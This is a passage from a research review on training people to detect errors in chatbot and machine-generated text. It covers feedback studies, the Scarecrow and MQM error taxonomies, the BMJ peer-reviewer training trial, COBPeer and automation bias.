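| All correct | 67% gave way | 38% gave way |
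| All wrong | 21% gave way | 48% gave way |

Without feedback, students followed an AI adviser that had been wrong four times about as readily as one that had been right, and the difference was not significant. With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad adviser and trust the good one, but they then missed the good adviser's error more often than students who had received no feedback (67% against 38%). The researchers tested the overall pattern but not this pair of figures separately, and each figure comes from only about 50 students. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who plans to train graders on a representative sample of a chatbot's work, because if the chatbot is usually right, graders who see the answers may learn to stop checking.

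Several results indicate that students were learning about the source rather than the arguments. Some students saw only a hint naming an answer, with no conversation or reasoning to examine. Feedback had a similar effect on them (25% followed the previously correct adviser and 6% the previously wrong one), and on the main measure its effect did not differ significantly between hints and conversations.

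In an earlier experiment with feedback, Jones and colleagues let the AI argue for the truth in about half of the final conversations. Students gave way to 82% of the false arguments and 76% of the true ones. If giving way counts as accepting an answer and holding out counts as flagging it, their catch rate was 18% and their false-alarm rate 24%, so their d′ was around zero or slightly below. The students had been least confident on these questions, which probably explains some of the failure. Pooled data from two experiments show that in their first conversations, on questions where they felt sure, students gave way to 84% of true arguments and 57% of false ones. People can apparently judge an argument to some extent when they know the subject, but in the experiment without feedback, the gap between these two rates did not widen over the first four conversations. The researchers could not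 tell whether feedback would have widened it, because students who see the answers also learn which adviser to trust.

A good feedback exercise might instead teach people which kinds of question an AI gets wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried this with crowd workers who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. An algorithm selected practice questions to cover the AI's strong and weak areas. After each question, workers saw how they and the AI had done and wrote down a lesson about when to trust it. About half of the workers correctly identified the area where the AI failed, and those workers did better afterwards. However, they may have been more able to begin with, so the lesson may not explain the difference. Mozannar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which seven hand-picked examples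 made people better at detecting the failures of an AI that answered questions about pictures.

A worker who has learned that the AI is bad at comparing dates, for example, knows to check those answers more carefully. This is useful, but the worker is still predicting errors from the type of question. That would not help them catch a mistake in an area where the AI is normally reliable, and they would have to learn new weak spots when a new version of the AI has different ones.

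### What feedback on errors would require

None of these experiments gave readers a series of machine-written texts, told them after each one whether they had found the mistakes, and then tested them on new texts. Some journal reviewers received feedback on errors planted in papers, which comes closer.

One obstacle is the difficulty of establishing the correct answers. Researchers know who wrote each passage in an authorship experiment because they generated the machine-written half themselves. An answer key for errors requires expert checking, and a wrong entry would teach readers to distrust a sound argument or accept a faulty one. Jones and colleagues point out that prompt and unambiguous feedback is rare outside the laboratory, since people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know. The consequences of bad financial or career advice may take years to appear, and other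 factors also contribute to them. Historical questions may never be settled. Feedback training in error detection is therefore most practical in subjects such as arithmetic, where answers are easy to check, but readers could often check those answers without any training.

Another difficulty is that feedback on whether a text contains an error may not show the reader where the error is. In authorship detection, the label "a machine wrote this" applies to the whole passage, and any habit of style in it may be a useful sign. But a chatbot's 400-word answer can have one wrong step among twenty sound ones. If the reader learns only that the answer is wrong, she may blame its cheerful tone or long introduction and look for those next time, though they have nothing to do with correctness. She would then need many more examples to discover her mistake. Feedback that identifies the faulty sentence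 and explains what is wrong with it removes the guesswork, but an expert has to mark up every practice text beforehand.

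## Error categories and marking the faulty passage

Marking up a text sentence by sentence is slow work for an expert preparing a lesson, but readers can also do the marking themselves as training. The trainer gives them a list of error types to look for. When they find an error, they highlight the exact words, name the type, rate how serious it is and write down what is wrong.

A reader who only has to accept or reject a text can reject it because the tone seems off, and nobody will know why. If she has to highlight the mistake, she needs to find one, and a colleague can check whether she was right. She also makes many small decisions instead of one overall judgment, which makes skimming harder.

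### One paragraph, seven marks

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, introduced Scarecrow, a taxonomy of ten error types that ordinary people can learn in one or two hours. They demonstrated it on a paragraph that GPT-3 wrote to continue a news article, which began by saying that Apple might finally build a car.

GPT-3 wrote that, according to the Financial Times, Apple was talking to manufacturers about an electric vehicle. It described this as the "loose ends" of the launch of CarPlay, Apple's software for car dashboards. It listed things Apple had supposedly done for CarPlay, and ended by mentioning the company's 2015 developer conference and making a joke about Mondays. The researchers marked seven problems in the paragraph, although it reads smoothly at first.

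| Passage | Error type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "loose ends" | Grammar and usage | The phrase doesn't fit the talks or the launch |
| The turn to CarPlay | Off-prompt | CarPlay involves cars but has nothing to do with building one |
| Hiring 1,200 engineers | Commonsense | A company would not hire so many people during a launch |
| Building a testing track | Commonsense | Dashboard software doesn't need a driving track |
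| Developing a Lincoln Navigator | Commonsense | This car already exists, and Apple would develop its own |
| Poaching Burberry's head of product design | Commonsense | A fashion designer would lack the technical knowledge |
| The conference and the joke | Off-prompt | The text changes the subject |

Each mark also gets a severity from 1 to 3. Calling a man named Paul "she" is a severity 1 error because readers can ignore it, while a severity 3 error almost ruins the text. The scale measures how much an error disrupts reading, so a wrong date in a smooth sentence would probably count as minor, though a history teacher would care about it more than about an awkward phrase.

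None of the seven marks concerns the statement about the Financial Times. A reader can't tell from the paragraph whether the newspaper ever reported such talks. Scarecrow has a label for such claims, "needs Google", and the researchers told workers to apply it without looking anything up.

### What trained crowd workers noticed

Dou and colleagues first let crowd workers describe problems in their own words, then developed the ten types from those descriptions. Five types are language errors, three are factual errors, and two are "reader issues", meaning passages that a reader can't judge without help.

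The training cost $40 per worker. After learning each error type, workers marked an example of it in a short text, in ten exercises worth 5 points each. They also answered ten multiple-choice questions worth 3 points each and marked the errors in a full paragraph for the last 20 points. That paragraph had seven known errors, and workers who found five received full marks. Only those who scored at least 90 out of 100 could go on to the paid work.

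Ten workers annotated each of the 1,300 paragraphs, producing about 13,000 annotations (one per worker per paragraph) and marking over 41,000 spans.

Dou and colleagues did not compare trained workers with untrained ones. Everyone who annotated the paragraphs had passed the test, so the results show what people can do after this training but not how much of that ability came from the training.

The workers often disagreed. The table shows how one worker's marks compared with the combined marks of the nine others, counted in words.

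| Error type | Group | Share of her marked words that the others also marked | Share of the others' marked words that she also marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Language | 88% | 35% |
| Off-prompt | Language | 88% | 31% |
| Incoherent | Language | 69% | 15% |
| Self-contradiction | Language | 51% | 9% |
| Grammar and usage | Language | 30% | 4% |
| Bad math | Factual | 72% | 14% |
| Encyclopedic (a fact she knows to be wrong) | Factual | 22% | 3% |
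| Commonsense | Factual | 17% | 2% |
| Needs Google | Reader issue | 78% | 20% |
| Technical jargon | Reader issue | 61% | 12% |

Commonsense and encyclopedic errors were the hardest by this measure, and they matter most to someone checking whether a text is true. The types with the best agreement, repetition and straying from the topic, are visible in the text itself. The last column is not a true catch rate, because the nine other workers also made mistakes, and two workers who noticed the same problem but highlighted different words or chose different types count as disagreeing. Still, Dou and colleagues found in pilot studies that each worker had only a low to moderate chance of noticing a given error, though most of the errors workers marked were real.

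Krippendorff's α was above 0.6 for every error type and above 0.8 for most, whereas it never exceeded 0.11 in the GPT-3 authorship experiment. This difference doesn't mean that the taxonomy gave workers a shared standard. Workers leave nearly all words unmarked for a rare error type, so they agree on nearly all words whether or not they notice the same errors. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that α can be deceptively high for this reason. They therefore also calculated what share of the words that at least one worker marked with a given error type were marked with the same type by a second worker. For one type the share was only 12%, even though α was 0.98.

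The workers also recognised few false facts. In an average sample of 50 GPT-3 paragraphs, each with ten readers, they applied "needs Google" 483 times and marked an encyclopedic error 14 times. Learning a list of error types can't give readers the facts they lack, such as which prime minister governs which country, but it can help them notice that they don't know, which is useful if they then look it up.

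False alarms are harder to judge. Workers made about 2.9 marks per reading on paragraphs by human journalists, compared with 3.0 on GPT-3's paragraphs at its standard settings. Many marks on the human text were reader issues, which are not errors. But the error workers marked most often in human text was straying from the topic, and Dou and colleagues suspect that many of these marks were false alarms. Readers who have just learned ten ways a text can go wrong may be inclined to see problems that aren't there.

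### Professional translators and crowd workers

Translation researchers have used error taxonomies for longer. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators compare a translation with the original and mark each error with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula turns the marks into a score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) counted 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones, so a sentence with one major mistranslation and one minor awkward phrase scores 6, and a sentence with no marked errors scores 0.

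Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM on translations from WMT 2020, a yearly competition between translation systems. The professionals ranked the systems very differently from the competition's own raters, who were crowd workers for Chinese to English and a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. For Chinese to English, the two rankings were negatively correlated. Unlike the competition's raters, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation.

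The professionals differed from the other raters in expertise as well as in method, so this comparison cannot show whether the taxonomy explains the result. The crowd workers who rated Chinese to English also saw a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, and most sentences got at most one rating from the competition, while each got three from the professionals.

Freitag and colleagues also collected ratings on a scale from 0 to 6, without error marking, from crowd workers and a separate group of professionals. These ratings help distinguish between the two explanations. The table shows how each group ranked two human translations. The German one was a deliberately free paraphrase, which is harder to rate than a literal translation.

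| Raters and method | Human paraphrase in German | Human translation from Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Competition raters, 0 to 100 | 10th of 10 | 9th of 9 |
| Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | 5th of 10 | 7th of 10 |
| Professionals, 0 to 6 | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |
| Professionals, MQM | 3rd of 10 | 2nd of 10 |

On the same 0 to 6 scale, professionals recognised the quality of both translations, but crowd workers didn't. Professionals who used the taxonomy ranked both translations the same as professionals who didn't, and the two groups mostly agreed on the other systems too. So expertise probably explains most of the difference between professionals and crowd workers.

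Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still necessary when systems are close in quality. They point to two Chinese-to-English systems that differed by only 0.04 points on the professionals' plain scale and by much more under MQM (0.29 points, from the published scores). But MQM scores are more spread out in general. The gap between the two systems was 29% of the range between the best and worst machine systems on the plain scale and 35% under MQM, so MQM separated them only slightly better.

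The two methods agreed less on individual sentences, where their correlation was only about 0.5. One of them must be wrong fairly often, but the study cannot show which, because the researchers treated MQM as the standard. Nobody measured how many errors each group caught.

The error categories may not be the useful part of the procedure. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), annotators highlighted errors and rated their severity without naming the type, then gave an overall score. On English to German translations from 12 systems and one human, this produced evaluations as good as MQM's in less time and without MQM specialists. If this holds for other kinds of text, a trainer could skip most of the categories and teach people to mark the faulty passages. But two methods can give equally good scores and still differ in how many errors readers find.

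There is some evidence that marked errors matter in practice. Reiter's *Lets use error annotations to evaluate systems!* cites an evaluation in which doctors marked errors in computer-generated summaries of conversations with patients. The number of errors they found correlated highly with the time it took to correct the summaries. Reiter recommends error annotation by people who know the subject over ratings by crowd workers.

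### Experts and newer language models

*Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (Sachdeva, Song and colleagues, 2024) presents HaluQuestQA, a dataset that applies span annotation to the kind of answer people get from chatbots. For each of seven subjects, from physics to law, the researchers recruited three people with a relevant degree and gave them a trial batch of ten questions. The experts then compared a human answer from Reddit with one by GPT-4 for 698 questions and marked about 1,800 errors of five types: false assumptions in the question, factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, and unhelpful examples or sources.

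Subject knowledge helped with some of these. One human answer included the claim that uranium is a fairly rare element, which an expert marked as false, citing the World Nuclear Association. A crowd worker trained on Scarecrow might have marked the same words as "needs Google" or passed over them.

According to the experts, most of the text in both kinds of answer was accurate and relevant, but important information was often missing. Scarecrow gave its annotators no label for omissions, but *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) has a category for statements that are technically true but misleading because they leave out something important. What trained readers find therefore depends partly on which list of error categories they learned. Reporting checklists can similarly affect what journal reviewers find.

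The study did not include untrained readers or experts working without the list. Its agreement score measured whether experts preferred the same answer, not whether they marked the same errors. Krippendorff's α for these preferences averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. The experts preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given one group of readers a taxonomy and another group free rein on the same language-model output, and then counted the errors that each found. Several recent projects used taxonomies, but in ways that don't answer the question:

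- In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), annotators trained on defined error types agreed very well on which texts contained a planted error (a Cohen's κ of 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But they saw the original text beside the altered one, so they could compare the two and did not have to find the error unaided.
- Annotators for *HalluScope* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, checked marked errors against 12 types. They usually agreed that a passage was wrong, and most of their disagreements were about its type. Someone else had marked the passages beforehand.
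- Professionals in *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) marked errors in literary translations and then gave an overall score. They had just listed the errors when they gave the score, so it cannot show what they would have noticed without the list.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students in medical fields and AI researchers to review chatbot answers to patients' questions. The reviewers first judged each answer as a whole, then went through it section by section, marking inaccuracies and commenting on them. Their agreement on which sections contained errors was poor (α = 0.15), which suggests that a structured review can miss errors.

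Cecil and Freedman also had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for errors. They then sent 834 sections to medical experts for a final decision, mostly sections where the reviewers disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. The experts found errors in 703 of them. On average, only about one in six of the reviewers who judged each of those 703 sections had found an error. Because the researchers had selected difficult sections, this is not a catch rate for ordinary text. The experts' decisions are also open to question, because they had read the earlier comments and because pairs of experts who judged the same section agreed very little (α = 0.05). But reviewers clearly still missed a lot when they went through a text section by section.

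### Several readers instead of one

Dou and colleagues assigned ten workers to each paragraph because a single worker would miss most of the errors. This is a sensible way to collect data, but the combined marks of several readers can be mistaken for the result of training.

Suppose that three graders independently mark the same chatbot answers, and that each catches 40% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. These are the rates of the invented grader in the first section before her course. Without learning anything, the three together catch about 78% of the wrong answers, because the chance that all three miss one is 0.6³, or about 22%. They also wrongly flag about 27% of the sound answers, because the chance that all three leave one alone is 0.9³, or about 73%.

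| Who flags the answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| At least one of three graders | 78% | 27% | 1.40 |
| At least two of three graders | 35% | 3% | 1.53 |
| At least one of ten graders | 99% | 65% | 2.12 |

The improvement in d′ is real, because three readers have more information than one. A single grader who became more suspicious until she flagged 27% of the sound answers would catch about 66% of the wrong ones, while the group catches 78%. But no individual grader has improved. A study that compared the combined marks of three trained readers with the marks of one untrained reader would find nearly twice the catch rate even if the training was useless. A fair comparison needs the same number of readers on both sides and the same rule for combining their marks.

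If the employer acts whenever one grader objects, the group catches far more errors but raises many false alarms. If two graders must agree, the group catches slightly fewer errors than a single grader would, but almost never objects to a sound answer. In authorship detection, the majority vote of Russell and colleagues' five freelancers was more accurate than they were individually.

These figures assume that the graders' mistakes are independent, which is rarely true because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose that half of the wrong answers contain obvious errors, which each grader catches 70% of the time, and the other half contain subtle errors, which each catches 10% of the time. Each grader still catches 40% overall, but three graders together catch 97% of the obvious errors and 27% of the subtle ones, or 62% of all errors instead of 78%. In the extreme case, every grader catches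 the same 40% of the errors, and extra graders add nothing.

All 12 experts in Dong and colleagues' study missed the mistake about DNA copying on their first viewing. If each had independently had a 40% chance of noticing it, all 12 would miss it in about one in 460 such cases. More likely, most of them lacked the same piece of knowledge. Training could make this problem worse, because readers who have learned the same list will probably look for the same things. Adding readers with different backgrounds may help more than adding readers from the same course.

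Professional annotators miss errors too. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave translators a text that a colleague had already marked. The second translator deleted 21% to 25% of the colleague's marks, depending on the language pair, and added new ones equal to 55% to 59% of the original number. The first translator had therefore found less than 60% of the errors on the final list, and both may have missed others.

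A colleague's marks also influence people. Riley and colleagues planted false marks on passages that no annotator had objected to, and the second translators left 13% of these marks unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. One translator kept 79% of them. Second readers who start from someone else's marks are not independent and may pass on the first reader's false alarms.

Some of the translators reviewed their own earlier annotations and marked 30% to 41% more errors, without seeing a colleague's work or receiving training in between. An increase from a second look at the same text can therefore be mistaken for a training effect.

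## Training expert reviewers on errors planted in scientific papers

The studies of error categories do not show how many more errors people find because of training. Researchers at the BMJ, a British medical journal, measured this by randomly assigning several hundred expert reviewers to training or no training and counting how many known errors each one found. People had written the papers, and the trial took place long before today's chatbots. But it is some of the best evidence on whether training helps people find mistakes, because none of the experiments on machine-generated text described so far combined expert readers, random assignment to training and a known set of errors.

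### The BMJ trial

Peer reviewers are researchers who advise a journal's editor whether to publish a paper. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 of the BMJ's reviewers, about half of those they considered. They took three published reports of randomised controlled trials (experiments in which chance decides who gets which treatment). All three compared ways of organising clinical work, so a reviewer from any medical speciality could follow them. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each paper.

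All reviewers assessed the first paper without training. One group then attended a full-day workshop on what the BMJ's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial critically. A second group received a self-taught package by post, with five exercises based on the workshop materials. A control group got no training. The researchers sent the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months later. They used the planted errors to test reviewers, while the lessons taught critical appraisal in general.

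Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, and the three groups did about equally well. The table shows the later results.

| | Control group | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found in the second paper | 2.13 (24%) | 2.96 (33%) | 3.14 (35%) |
| Major errors found in the third paper | 2.71 (30%) | 3.18 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |
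| Recommended rejecting the second paper | 76% | 84% | 92% |

On the second paper, reviewers with the self-taught package found one more major error than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and those who attended the workshop found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). These are large relative improvements, since the control group found only about two errors, but even the self-taught group missed nearly two thirds of the major errors. The trained reviewers did not spend significantly longer than the control group, so extra reading time probably doesn't explain their gains.

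Untrained reviewers in the control group found fewer errors in the second paper than in the first, so the second paper was probably harder. Without that comparison, the self-taught group's improvement from about 2.6 errors before training to 3.1 after it would have understated the effect of training by roughly half.

A training package sent by post did at least as well as a day with the editors, and is cheaper. The package's advantage may be partly due to who stayed in the trial. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some reviewers who never used the package also ignored the request to review the second paper, which would have left a more diligent group. The gains remained after the researchers adjusted for how many errors each reviewer had found in the first paper, but this adjustment cannot fully correct for differences in diligence.

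Dropout was a problem in every group. Reviewers who completed only the first review had found fewer major errors in it than those who continued (2.11 versus 2.67). In their meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) counted 418 reviewers in the trial's final analysis and rated the trial's risk of bias from missing data as high.

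### Which errors reviewers missed

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed the same trial by type of error. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance affected who received which treatment. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper had found this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, who also found fewer errors overall. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context.

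This pattern makes sense, because random assignment defines a randomised trial and any course on appraising trials will cover it. A reviewer probably has to know or look up something outside the paper to notice that it misrepresents its context. Crowd workers marking GPT-3's text had similar difficulty with false facts.

Reviewers may have noticed some of the errors they did not report. Schroter and colleagues point out that a reviewer who has found enough errors to recommend rejection may stop looking for more, or at least stop reporting them. The measured catch rate would then be too low in all three groups. The true effect of training could be larger or smaller than the measured one, depending on whether training made reviewers look further or only taught them what to put in a review.

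The trial was also unusual in that the reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. Some searched for the papers and found the published originals. Of these, some assumed that the paper must be good, while others realised that someone had deliberately corrupted it and looked harder. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, argued in Times Higher Education that artificial studies of peer review remove its social context and tend to confirm what their designers already believed. This is a fair objection to using the 29% as an estimate of how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work, but it matters less for comparing trained and untrained reviewers, who all faced the same artificial task.

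### Better at finding errors, or quicker to reject

Trained reviewers were more likely to recommend rejection, and this effect lasted. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group recommended it, compared with 74% of the control group. Rejection was the right recommendation for papers this bad, but the trial included no sound papers, so it's impossible to tell whether trained reviewers would also have rejected more good ones.

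The same gap affects the error counts. Training could have raised them by making reviewers more willing to report doubts, even though reviewers got credit only for identifying a specific planted error. A reviewer who half suspected a problem with the randomisation might have kept quiet before training and mentioned it afterwards, and she might also have mentioned more problems that didn't exist. Schroter and colleagues did not report how many mistaken objections reviewers made, so the trial provides a catch rate but no false-alarm rate.

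The researchers also had two editors score the quality of each review on a scale from 1 to 5. After training, the self-taught group scored 0.29 points higher than the control group, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to an editor. Over 80% of trainees in each group had expected their reviews to improve. Like the crowd workers who practised spotting fake hotel reviews, the trainees liked the training more than its measured effects justified.

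### Did the gains last?

Schroter and colleagues concluded that the benefit was no longer apparent at the later test. Trained reviewers found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, but the control group improved more, which reduced the gap to 0.66 errors for the self-taught package and 0.47 for the workshop. These gaps were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the first review and for multiple comparisons. The control group's improvement may have come from an easier third paper, or practice on the first two may have taught untrained reviewers some of what the others had learned in training.

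Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a slightly more favourable conclusion in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023). The review combined 10 randomised trials, but only one of them measured error detection. In that trial, trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine major errors (about 36%), and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (30%). The difference of 0.55 errors has a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.90, or roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. Cochrane has low certainty in this result.

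These figures almost certainly come from the BMJ trial, because the untrained average matches the control group's score on the third paper and the trained average lies between the scores of the two trained groups. Cochrane's review therefore does not independently confirm the trial. It does suggest that the effect after several months was smaller rather than zero, since the same modest difference can produce both an interval that excludes zero and a non-significant adjusted test. The best estimate is that a day of training, or a package of exercises, still helped experts find about half an error more per paper months later.

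Adding a reviewer with different knowledge may work better than training. Bruce and colleagues pooled two small trials in which a journal added a statistician to its usual reviewers, and the final papers were better by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98). In the same meta-analysis, training did not improve the quality of reviews. Because one result concerns papers and the other concerns reviews, they can't establish that adding a statistician works better than training. They are consistent with the findings on translators, where expertise seemed to matter more than the method of marking errors.

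### Checking a paper against a list

The BMJ's reviewers had to notice errors unaided. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave reviewers a narrower task and an online tool, COBPeer, to help with it. The tool covers eight of the most important areas of CONSORT, a guideline that lists what a report of a randomised trial should include, such as how the researchers assigned patients and what harms occurred. Reviewers answer specific yes-or-no questions about whether the paper contains each piece of information. They also compare the paper's main outcome with the one the researchers registered beforehand, to see whether it changed.

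Before using the tool, reviewers completed an online module that explained each area and gave them two extracts from published trials to assess, with detailed feedback on every answer. They got only 60% of the exercises right on average. The module was closer to training on errors with feedback than anything in the BMJ trial.

The 119 participants were junior researchers, mostly doctors, who had never reviewed a trial report. Each assessed one manuscript using COBPeer. The study team compared these assessments, and the journals' own reviews of the same manuscripts, with the judgement of two experienced specialists in evidence reviews.

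On the eight areas from CONSORT, the juniors caught 86% of the incomplete ones and the usual reviewers caught 20%. Chauvin and colleagues call this catch rate sensitivity, the usual medical term, which is different from d′. The juniors' specificity, the share of complete areas they correctly left alone, was lower, at 61% compared with 77%. The table also includes the check for a changed outcome and shows false-alarm rates (100% minus specificity).

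| Item | Caught with COBPeer | Caught in usual review | False alarms with COBPeer | False alarms in usual review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine items together | 84% | 19% | 37% | 20% |
| Whether the trial was registered | 89% | 11% | 5% | 12% |
| Hiding upcoming treatment assignments | 82% | 8% | 28% | 12% |
| Harms to patients | 97% | 10% | 92% | 25% |
| Changed main outcome | 61% | 11% | 23% | 2% |

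Overall, the juniors distinguished inadequate from adequate items with a d′ of about 1.3, compared with about 0 for the usual reviewers. The usual reviewers raised concerns about 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, so their comments were almost no help to an editor in identifying missing information. The juniors also had a much lower threshold for raising concerns (c of about −0.3 compared with 0.9), but this does not fully explain why they caught more of the inadequate items.

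The results varied a lot by item. Checking for a registration is simple, and all of the juniors' practice answers on it were correct. On harms, they flagged nearly every paper whether or not anything important was missing, partly because the tool is strict. One missing detail was enough to make an area incomplete, while the specialists objected only if the omission would be a real obstacle to including the trial in an evidence review. So some of the false alarms were probably real but minor omissions. However, the specialists changed their minds about only eight of the 372 disputed cases that the researchers asked them to recheck.

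The comparison could not isolate the effect of training. The juniors had one job, knew they were in a study, and had the list of questions in front of them. The usual reviewers had to judge the whole paper, and nobody had prompted them to check its reporting. If they noticed a gap but considered it too minor to mention, they were counted as having missed it. On the other hand, Chauvin and colleagues compared a single junior's comments with the combined comments of all the usual reviewers, who numbered about 2.5 per paper. They did not randomly assign reviewers to the two conditions, and they did not test the tool and the module separately.

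The tool probably explains much of the result. Bruce and colleagues found that checklists did not improve the final papers in two trials, and Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check items on a reporting checklist had little or no effect on how complete the papers were. COBPeer went further by making reviewers answer each question. But every question on the first eight areas asks whether something is present. A paper can fully describe a trial that was badly randomised, or report all its results and draw the wrong conclusion from them.

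### Training raters to a shared standard

Employers have long faced a related problem, because two managers may score the same employee quite differently. Trainers first tried warning managers about common rating mistakes, such as being too lenient. This gave inconsistent results, and in 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training instead, according to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024). It aims to give every rater the same idea of what good and bad performance look like.

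A session on customer service might start with a description of what deserves a score of 1, 3 or 5. The trainees then watch a recorded call and score it. The trainer shares the experts' score and the reason for it, for example that the employee was friendly but never solved the problem. The trainees score more calls until their ratings come close to the experts'.

In a 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, Woehr and Huffcutt compared frame-of-reference training with three other kinds of rater training. Roch, Woehr and colleagues analyzed over four times as many studies in *Rater training revisited* (2012) and concluded that frame-of-reference training is effective at improving rating accuracy. But in Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, 47 surgeons assessed trainees who were stitching and tying knots, and the training had no significant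 effect on their assessments.

In this research, accuracy usually means closeness to a standard score, so a rater can become more accurate without finding more errors. Suppose an essay deserves 3 out of 5 because it gets an important date wrong. A grader who misses the error but dislikes the introduction may also give it a 3, and she will count as perfectly accurate. If the experts who set the standard also missed the error and gave the essay a 4, training will teach her to give it a 4. Woehr and Huffcutt's meta-analysis listed observational accuracy, which concerns what raters noticed, as a separate outcome from rating accuracy.

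Training on scales has the same limitation when the raters are scientists. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed public health professors a video about scoring grant proposals. Professors who saw the video chose the correct score for sample descriptions more often, agreed more with one another, and spent longer reading the criteria than those who did not see it. They learned what the numbers on the scale mean, which helps funders who want consistent scores, but the researchers did not measure whether they found more flaws in a proposal. Cochrane rated the evidence for the gain in agreement as very low certainty, based on what appears to be the same trial, with 75 participants.

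Frame-of-reference training could still help people who check machine-generated text if the standard were a set of marked errors instead of a score. Trainees would mark the errors in a chatbot's answer, compare their marks with an expert's, and discuss the mistakes they had missed.

### Would the training work on machine-written text?

None of the studies in this section tested reviewers on text from a language model, so the case for transfer depends on how similar reviewing papers is to checking machine-generated text. Much of the skill is the same. A reviewer who has learned to ask how a trial assigned its patients can ask this about a trial that a chatbot summarises, and a conclusion that goes beyond the data is an error in either kind of text. Doctors who review an AI's medical advice need this kind of judgement too.

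But a model can also make errors that a course on critical appraisal does not cover. It may cite a paper that doesn't exist, or describe a real one accurately except for reversing its main result. The reviewer has to look up the source to catch these errors, while the BMJ's training covered how to judge a trial from the paper itself. Schroter and colleagues also warned that their results might not extend to studies other than randomised trials, even in papers written by people.

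The surface signs of errors also differ in machine-generated text. An author who forgets to say how patients were assigned may not have understood why it matters, so a gap in the report is a clue to a weakness in the study. A language model can fill in every item a guideline requires with fluent, plausible text, whether or not it is true. A junior researcher using COBPeer might then find nothing missing and pass the paper. The check for a changed outcome should work better, because it compares the paper with an outside record. But it was also among the harder parts of the module, where participants got only slightly more than half of the answers right.

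Another difference is that a journal reviewer can reject a paper after finding one fatal flaw, while someone who wants to correct a chatbot's report and use it has to find all the errors. In the BMJ trial, biased randomisation often seems to have been enough for reviewers to reject the paper. Training that makes people quicker to recognise a hopeless paper would not help much with a report that is mostly right.

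Longer training in a subject might transfer better than a workshop, because it gives reviewers knowledge they can use on any text. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviewing, though people who choose such training probably differ from other reviewers in other ways. They suggest journals could try something between a one-day workshop and a year-long course.

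Researchers could adapt the BMJ's design to test directly whether this training helps with machine-generated text. They would train half of a group of experts on papers written by people, then give the whole group reports written by a language model, some with known errors and some without. The reports without errors would provide the false-alarm rate that the original trial lacked. The group would also check reports written by people, which would show how much of any gain carries over to the model's reports.

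## Courses on how AI goes wrong, and warnings during use

The BMJ's reviewers learned how to judge a clinical trial, and those lessons would apply whoever had written the paper. AI-literacy courses instead teach how language models produce text, what mistakes the models tend to make and how to use them sensibly. They don't teach the subject of the text, so readers rely on what they already know about it, and the same course can be used in a history class or a hospital.

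A course can tell people that AI makes mistakes, or it can let them run into mistakes during practice. Being told might change what they expect of AI in general, and practice might change how they check its answers. Software can also warn readers that a particular answer may be wrong. Such a warning can help even if they have learned nothing, because the software has done part of the checking for them.

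### Too much trust and too little

These courses and warnings are mainly meant to reduce automation bias, which can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

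Automation researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. Accepting a chatbot's false answer is a commission error.

Training against automation bias can also over-correct, leading people to reject sound answers they would have accepted before and raising their false-alarm rate.

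### Being told that AI makes mistakes

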